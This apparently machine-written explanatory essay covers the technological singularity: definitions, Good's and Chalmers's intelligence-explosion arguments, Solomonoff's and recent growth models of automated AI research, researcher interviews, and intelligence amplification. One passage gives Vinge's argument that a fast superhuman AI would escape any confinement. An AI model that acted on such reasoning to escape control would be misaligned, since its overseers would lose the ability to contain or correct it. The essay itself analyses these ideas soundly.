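# The technological singularity and intelligence amplification: rival accounts of the threshold and how to plan long projects around it

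## What is meant by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in history at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, and civilisation then changes so fast and so deeply that earlier expectations stop applying. That intelligence might belong to computers or to people whose minds technology has improved. Writers disagree about which would come first and whether a singularity can happen at all. They also disagree about what the word means, and a fair amount of the argument since the 1980s has been between people using different definitions.

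The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician who created game theory and did early work on computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. Ulam gave the subject one sentence and did not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite. Ulam did not record whether von Neumann had this technical meaning in mind, but it suits a remark about the loss of familiar order better than one about endless growth.

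### Vinge's definition

Vernor Vinge gave the word its present use. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, wrote science fiction, and first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, he likened the coming change to the centre of a black hole. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said that he and von Neumann both foresaw a situation that nobody could know in advance, but that for him the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans.

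*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk given at a NASA symposium, is the text that later writers cite most. Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and attributed it to "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence". He saw four ways to create such entities.

- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
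- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between person and computer might become so intimate that the user would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. The extreme case is a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, and links them to a computer.
- Biology might improve the natural human intellect. One version is reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genome of a future child, for example by embryo selection or editing.

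All of these except the biological one depend on better computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. From that trend Vinge concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, four years of that range remain. In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic future he could see.

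The interface and biology routes belong to what Vinge called intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising people's intellectual abilities through tools, interfaces, brain implants or biology. He contrasted IA with AI, which builds a new mind, and he defined IA broadly. Any improvement in how people find and share information counted to some degree, and he thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also guessed that IA would be easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in people. The border between the two is not sharp, because advances in one help the other. Whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer copy of a particular brain, falls on the border because it uses a machine to run a mind that began as a person's.

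Vinge would not have counted fast progress alone as a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He reasoned from a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. That speedup came from a new kind of mind, so on this reasoning a society of ordinary people who invent faster is still in the human regime. People still think of the next step, and they still understand the results and find uses for them at the old speed.

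He also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware would become very powerful but then stop improving because nobody had managed to automate the design work, and no superhuman intelligence would emerge. He thought people would probably remember that period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

### Three meanings of one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine heavily overlapping senses of "singularity" in the literature and pointed out that even Vinge's essay uses more than one. Three of the nine cause most of the confusion.

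One meaning is a change of regime, in which the world works by different rules after the event, as it did after humans appeared. Another is a prediction horizon, a date past which people today cannot foresee what happens. The third comes from mathematics, where a growth curve that reaches infinity at a definite date is said to have a finite-time singularity. This is a property of the equation and does not imply that anything in the world will follow the curve to infinity.

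Vinge chose the word "singularity" with analogies to mathematics and physics in mind. In his 2005 slides, he describes the mathematical sense as "a place where some regularity property is lost" and adds that nothing there need become infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, sorted believers in the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one. The Accelerating Change school, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its bolder claim is that this change follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that minds better than human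 will make the future different in kind from the past. Its bolder claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart yourself. The Intelligence Explosion school, to which Yudkowsky belonged, holds that better minds can make still better minds. Its bolder claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, so that intelligence surges far past human level before it meets physical limits.

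Yudkowsky complained that people treat these accounts as one. Their core claims support each other, but their bolder claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's hardware trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is making a forecast that the Event Horizon rules out and assuming a pace of work that the Intelligence Explosion would have far exceeded by then.

His three schools do not match the three meanings one to one. The Event Horizon school covers two of them, because its core claim is a change of regime and its bold claim is the prediction horizon. None of the schools uses the third meaning, infinity, so the objection that nothing physical grows without limit is correct but does not refute any of them.

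The three meanings can occur separately, and the economist Robin Hanson describes a change of regime without the other two. Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, described the history of the world economy as a series of at least three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode the economy doubled at regular intervals, and each new mode doubled much faster than the last. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, and Hanson thinks he can say roughly what the next jump would look like. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that, if the next transition follows the pattern of the past two, growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that an economy which now doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those multipliers actually gives about three weeks to three months.) In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he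 said that he expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher" would be enough to cause it, whereas Vinge would require intelligence above the human level.

Superhuman minds could appear without progress accelerating. In Sandberg's example, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start and eventually surpasses it. People would probably experience this as sudden, because they notice differences between minds near their own level much more than differences between minds far below it.

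Prediction can hit a horizon without any increase in intelligence or growth towards infinity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recalls the "singular points" of James Clerk Maxwell, the nineteenth-century physicist. Prediction fails at these points because an imperceptible nudge can decide the outcome, as when it decides which valley you end up in from a watershed. Another of Maxwell's examples was the little spore that blights all the potatoes.

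Infinity on its own turns up in models of human population. Sandberg sets out one by the economist Michael Kremer, which rests on two assumptions. More people have more ideas, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people; and income per head stays at subsistence, so every improvement in technology soon turns into more people. Together these give

dL/dt = cL²

where L is the population and c a constant. If the population starts at L₀, the solution is L(t) = L₀ / (1 − cL₀t), and at the time t = 1/(cL₀) the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. In plainer terms, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so endlessly many doublings fit into a limited stretch of time. Ordinary people do all the inventing in this model. It also names the exact date of its own catastrophe, which is about as far from a prediction horizon as one can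 get. The real population stopped following the curve in the 1970s.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity. A model with a finite-time singularity may fit well for a while and then fail when a factor it left out becomes dominant, much as steady exponential growth often proves to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. If some measure of AI capability A grew at the rate A × log(A), it would follow an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every moment. A proof that AI progress has no finite-time singularity would therefore be rather weak evidence about whether a change of regime is coming.

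The prediction horizon is the weakest of the three when people put it in absolute form. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. He pointed out that you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. But a weak player can still bet quite safely that Deep Blue will win. Anyone who hopes to plan across the threshold depends on being able to predict something about the result without knowing the steps that lead to it.

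### Faster minds and better minds

"Greater than human" can also mean two things. One is a mind like ours that runs faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. He discussed it while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked in. If you were a prisoner who thought a million times faster than your jailers, you would live through a year in about thirty seconds of their time, and within a few years of your own you would surely find a way out. He added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of thought at that speed.

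Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, whatever its speed. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrated the idea by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life would ever add up to one human insight. He suspected that most speculation about superhuman intelligence was about the weak sort, and that thinking about the strong sort gave better guesses about life after the singularity. He guessed that strongly superhuman beings would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that parts of a self could be copied and merged, so it might become hard to say where one individual ended and another began.

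The philosopher David Chalmers drew nearly the same distinction in *The Singularity* (2010), separating a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and noting that either could in principle happen without the other. If machines of human level took over the design of computer chips, they might double processing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling would take two calendar years. The designers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series would finish in four years. As in Kremer's arithmetic, the result is a finite-time singularity, which physics would cut short in practice. The machines at the end would be no more intelligent than those at the start, because Chalmers does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence.

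The far end of the scale is usually called superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Chalmers sets a very high threshold, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

The difference between weakly and strongly superhuman intelligence affects the prediction horizon. What a weakly superhuman physicist discovers in a week is presumably something human physicists would have found eventually, given some thousands of years. We can't say what the discovery would be, but people could probably follow it. The argument that people cannot foresee or even understand what comes next therefore depends on strongly superhuman intelligence.

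### Outcome, process and mechanism

Writers often use "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" in place of "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish the three terms: the singularity is the end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement is the mechanism driving that process. Chalmers, however, uses "singularity" for the explosion itself.

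Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not just a single program rewriting its own code, provided that the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. Ord extends the term to cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

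Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advance into months or less. The mechanism can run without producing one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some version of the loop is already running, since AI companies report that AI has sped up their own research. It proposes testing whether the loop could sustain itself, so that AI progress kept accelerating even if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing.

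An explosion also doesn't guarantee the outcome. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. The outcome might also happen without an explosion, for instance through biology or along Sandberg's straight line.

Vinge's 2005 slides distinguish two kinds of transition by how long they take. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might still be debating afterwards when it began and ended. A hard takeoff is over in perhaps less than a hundred hours and gives no obvious warning.

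In 2026 several prominent people announced that the singularity had begun, a claim that is hard to judge without these distinctions. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same in a post that week. Shivam collected the replies in *AI singularity explained*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman himself believed the threshold had been met, and Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, objected that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, as far as he knew.

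Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that the singularity was here, in a lecture printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI systems speeding up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up, and he pointed to AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems and to drugs already in trials. He quoted Vinge in support. But Vinge's sentence begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, while Clark's definition requires only that AI speed progress up. A reader could accept every example in the lecture and still call the progress so far, in Vinge's terms, a glut of technical riches rather than a singularity.

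The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that anyone will notice the moment of the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, while everything still looks the same as before. The comparison fits a soft takeoff well. It also means that the lack of a visible break is weak evidence that the singularity hasn't happened.

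People who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether and how the threshold would come. There are four main views. The best known is that AI will improve itself past human level, and that Good's intelligence explosion will then carry it far beyond. A second is that people should raise their own intelligence first, so that humans are among the greater minds when these arrive. A third is that long-run trends in computing, technology and economic growth will lead to the threshold, whichever machine or method comes next. The fourth is that there will be no threshold, only familiar technical change with its usual obstacles and slowdowns.

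## The view that AI will improve itself past human level

On the first of the four views, people need to build only one machine that is better than they are at building machines. That machine builds a better one, which does the same, and before long machines are far more intelligent than humans. This view depends entirely on what happens once AI does AI research. It doesn't require anyone's brain to change or any historical trend to continue for decades.

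### Good's argument

I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that nobody would need to work. He thought this might lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

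His argument of 1965 is tighter, and it breaks into four steps.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine could do the same in its turn.

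Good concluded from this that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

This view depends largely on the fact that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine could beat everyone at chess and contract law without affecting the next machine. Once it is also the best designer of machines, the machines it designs are designers too, so improving them also improves the ability to design their successors.

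Good didn't spell out the repetition, but Chalmers gives a reason for it. A machine more intelligent than people can design a better machine than any that people can design. If people designed this first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, with the first machine in the place of the people.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. He was more accurate about how the machine would be built. He expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought the machine would have to carry out an enormous number of operations in parallel, which is a fair description of today's large neural networks running on highly parallel chips.

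Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. In his version, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon after that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that superintelligence. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also added the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument is therefore about what such systems would be able to do, and a decision to stop would not refute it.

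Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The argument is meant to show that nothing in principle rules out human-level AI, and it doesn't require AI to arrive by copying brains. Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour, which let him set aside the worry that an emulation might lack consciousness, since a machine that produces superintelligent results will change the world either way.

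None of this settles how large the steps will be. Suppose the first machine is ten points more intelligent than its designers on some scale, the next adds five points, the next two and a half, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never passes twenty points. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers thought this requirement was the most promising place to attack the argument. A journal later published replies from 27 authors, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on it.

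### Solomonoff's equations

Good also didn't say how long the process would take. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on machine learning, tried to estimate this in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He started from a machine with roughly the problem-solving ability of a human in a few fields, above all computer science. The first such machine would be very expensive to train, but copies would be cheap because its memory contents could be transferred to other machines. He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were responsible for progress in computer science, and that building ten thousand copies of the machine would take about ten years.

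The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. If the artificial computer scientists doubled the size of the research community, he reasoned, the cost would halve every two years instead. He turned this into a pair of equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here c is the size of the research community, including both people and machines, and x is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and a is a constant (0.1733) chosen so that x doubles every four years if the community never grows. In the first equation, money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows.

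In Solomonoff's model, the research community reaches infinite size at a definite date for any positive R. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculated that the community would become infinite in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the self-improvement loop, not the money.

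He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost a hundred billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost a hundred million. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the infinity point about 11 years later, around 2036. He didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

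The best-known version of the argument is simpler. Chalmers credits the idea to Solomonoff but takes the numbers from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. They are the ones behind the speed explosion described earlier, in which ever shorter doublings of computer speed add up to a finite time:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After five doublings, 3.875 years have passed and the machines run 32 times as fast. The infinitely many remaining doublings fit into the last six and a half weeks. Chalmers pointed out that if each new machine were also 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years, because the sequence would contain infinitely many machines.

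Robin Hanson objected at once in a reply on the Extropians mailing list, writing that "computer power does not equal smartness" (Hanson, 1996). Yudkowsky largely agreed that the series was not a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he called it an illustration of positive feedback and said that it did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He used it as a minimum case to argue that progress would no longer follow the human curve even if machines gained only speed, and that gains in intelligence would come on top of that.

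The weaker part of Solomonoff's model is his second equation, in which a research community of constant size keeps computing costs falling at a constant rate forever. Chan and colleagues point out that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware has taken more and more research labour, because people find the easy improvements first. Solomonoff's model omits this, which is why it produces an explosion however little anyone spends. The modern version includes it, and an explosion may or may not happen.

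### AI as a research workforce

Chan and colleagues published their account in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know more than most people about how that work is going and also have more of a stake in it.

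As AI gets better at research, it adds to the research workforce of the company that builds it. The larger workforce then builds better AI, which adds to the workforce again. This loop is a form of recursive self-improvement.

AI systems could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or a piece of one. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that allowed up to eight hours. If that equals a researcher's working day, ten trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. But even the low end is two million researchers, while the leading companies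 employ thousands. AI research would presumably go more slowly with a tenth as many people, which suggests that adding researchers would speed it up.

The automated workforce would also grow even if no one built more computers. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, and a good part of that drop came from better software. Once AI does all the research, even today's pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

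Technologies have often helped to make better ones. Engineers use computer chips to design computer chips, for example, but no chip explosion has followed. Chan and colleagues think AI is different because it takes over a growing share of an engineer's whole job, while better design tools speed up only one part of it. Each advance in AI software therefore speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

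Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues look at the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to handle tasks that take an expert several months. They say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close to it.

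### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can drive the loop in three ways. It can improve software (which here includes training methods, data and the research process as well as code), design better chips, or help produce more chips, for instance through robots that build and run chip factories. Solomonoff's equations were about hardware, since his artificial researchers lowered the price of computing. Most of the recent argument is about software alone.

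Part of the reason is that software has a shorter generation time, meaning the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. A company can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as it exists. A better chip design is of no use until someone manufactures and installs the chips, and a new factory takes years to build. AI is also getting good at software, where the work is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success, such as whether a change to a training method lowers the cost of training. AI companies have better data on their own work than on anybody else's, and a strong commercial reason to automate it first.

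Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics have often asked whether AI could build better chips fast enough. If AI can improve itself past human level through better software on existing chips, it doesn't need better chips first. The hardware loops would then come later and add to the gains from the software loop.

A software loop has its own obstacles. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model takes months. The growth equation includes only the first of these.

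### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress at that moment. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because the new researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

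Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Write E = kA, where k is a constant, put that into the equation, and it becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+e), where e = λ − β and c = k^λ.

Here e is the difference between the two exponents, not the base of natural logarithms. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^e. As the software gets better, this rate rises if e is positive and falls if e is negative.

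The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the same two exponents, λ/β. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of the research workforce. Under full automation, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce. So if r is above 1, each doubling of the workforce produces more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, each doubling produces one more, and growth is steadily exponential. If r is below 1, the feedback loop still improves the software, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

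The differences look small at first. The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality would take if the first took 4.5 months and β were 1.01.

| | r = 0.61 (e = −0.39) | r = 1 (e = 0) | r = 1.39 (e = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.9 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 5th doubling | 13 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
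| 11th doubling | 5.6 years | 4.5 months | 9 days |

Someone who watched only the first two doublings would have trouble telling the three columns apart, especially with noisy data.

In Forethought's account, going from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones would make progress faster than today's, whatever the value of r. The value of r determines whether progress then keeps accelerating from that higher speed or gradually slows down.

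It is also unclear what A stands for. If it is the efficiency of running AI, then more A means more researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that it isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. Hanson made the same complaint in another context in 1996. A million more copies of a competent researcher would amount at most to what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, whereas Good's conclusion was about minds far more intelligent than ours. Ord suggests that the model may still work as a lower bound, because an AI that can do research can always work on making AI more intelligent when that is more productive than making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues also consider the case in which A measures how efficiently a developer can train a more capable system. This requires assuming that gains in capability are equivalent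 to a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could easily be too pessimistic, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can do the work of one genius.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates that other researchers drew from the history of three subfields of AI. These values make e 0.39 and r about 1.39. The underlying estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three subfields the plausible range for r extends below 1. For the starting pace, they use an estimate that better software alone currently halves the computing power needed to train a given model about every 4.5 months.

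Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Adding up the whole endless series gives

4.5 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, solved the equation for the moment when A becomes infinite. If A₀ is its starting value, the answer is

T* = 1 / (e × c × A₀^e).

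They got 19.00 months too, but also 16.65 months, because "a doubling time of 4.5 months" can mean two things. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, growth becomes infinite after 19 months. If 4.5 months is how long doubling would take at a constant initial growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.9 months because growth speeds up, and growth becomes infinite after about 17 months.

The growth rate at any time t is the starting rate divided by (1 − t/T*). It reaches ten times the starting rate when t is nine tenths of T*, which is after 15 months on one reading and 17 on the other. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks, and the software is about 370 times better than at the start. In the model, this multiple then rises from 370 to infinity in less than two months.

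Nobody who uses the model believes its prediction for those last two months. Chan and colleagues say that it breaks down in the limit, because people or machines have to solve some problems one after another and hardware can only run so fast. They add that r must eventually drop below 1, when AI nears the physical limits of computation, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible before that. Solomonoff interpreted the infinity in his own model the same way forty years earlier. The proponents do take the earlier part of the curve seriously, up to about a tenfold pace.

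Even that earlier part depends heavily on the inputs. The time to infinity is proportional to the first doubling time, and 4.5 months is today's pace, with human researchers still doing much of the work. If millions of automated researchers tripled the pace on the first day, the 19 months would shrink to about six. On the other hand, λ = 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In the usual economic model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is lowered to 1, e falls to 0.28 and the time to infinity rises from 19 months to about 26. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ.

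Solomonoff might have defended the high value. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that two experts in the same head are better than two in the same room, because people share ideas slowly, mostly by talking, while the parts of a large machine can have complete and rapid access to each other. He expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive. This is a reason to expect a high λ for machines, but the figure of 1.40 comes from data on human researchers, who lack that access.

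Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random moments. The dividing line stays at r = 1, but the model now gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one. The relative uncertainty about the time left does not shrink as the explosion gets closer. An estimate that is uncertain by half when two years remain would still be uncertain by half when two months remain. Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

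### Who accepts this view

Many more AI researchers seem to believe that AI could recursively improve itself than believe that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about the supply of computing power.

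Most of them, seventeen in all, expected the same early steps, with AI first becoming very good at programming, then doing more of the research by itself, and finally running whole research projects. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Views didn't always follow this division, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A scientist at a leading company thought that self-improvement was already happening and would continue gradually, without a moment when somebody suddenly gets it to work.

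Each side had an explanation for the other's view. People at the companies said they had watched one argument after another about the limits of AI turn out to be wrong, and that academics were too far from the work to see this. Academics replied that their field had a long record of broken promises, and that companies that depend on investors have good reason to exaggerate. Several people added that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce some of the divide even if working at a company didn't change anyone's mind.

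The numbers don't represent the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. They found candidates through papers and workshops on related subjects, recommendations, and contacts from a training programme for AI safety research. People who already took the idea seriously were therefore more likely to be invited, although the team also deliberately looked for critics. The interviews are more than a year old and predate the rise in unsupervised research work that Anthropic reports.

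The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth" in capabilities. In the growth equation, growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, and each doubling takes as long as the last. So a researcher could agree that AI will improve itself exponentially without accepting that the pace will rise tenfold.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said that AI can already produce any number of research ideas but cannot tell which few are worth the computing time, a judgment that human experts with decades of experience also find hard.

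## The view that people should be amplified first

The second view is that people should become more intelligent before anyone builds a machine that outthinks them. Some of its most committed supporters today accept Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and they want more capable people first because they expect the explosion to kill everyone. Earlier supporters simply thought the world's problems had become too hard for unaided minds and that computers could help.

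### Machines that help people think

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a theory on the difference between good ideas and bad ones. He argued that ideas are easy to come by, since the noise in a vacuum tube will supply them endlessly, and that intelligence consists of selecting the right ones. About seventy years later, Field and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI can't tell good ideas from bad ones.

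An intelligence amplifier therefore has to multiply a person's power to select. If you choose between two plumbers, you make a one-bit selection, which a single yes or no can settle. When your secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory, that is a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby wanted to govern an economy in the same way. People would specify what they wanted, such as unemployment below 100,000, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine connected to the economy would then try random changes until it found an arrangement that met all the conditions.

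Ashby knew that random search can take impractically long. A problem with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each has 100^1000 possible solutions. But if you can settle each part separately, there are only 100,000 options to try, which takes little more than a day at one a second. He hoped that many social and economic problems would break up into parts like this.

A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, and his machines give him a thousand. Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would let people apply an IQ of a million to their problems. He saw little hope in looking for cleverer people, and compared it to the Romans breeding stronger slaves when they needed a steam engine. The person in his design chooses the goal and does little else, so most people today would probably call the machine AI.

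The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the person much more to do. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) compared the partnership between people and computers to that of a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive. People would set the goals, think of hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, plot the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. The person would take over if something very unlikely happened and the program had no routine for it.

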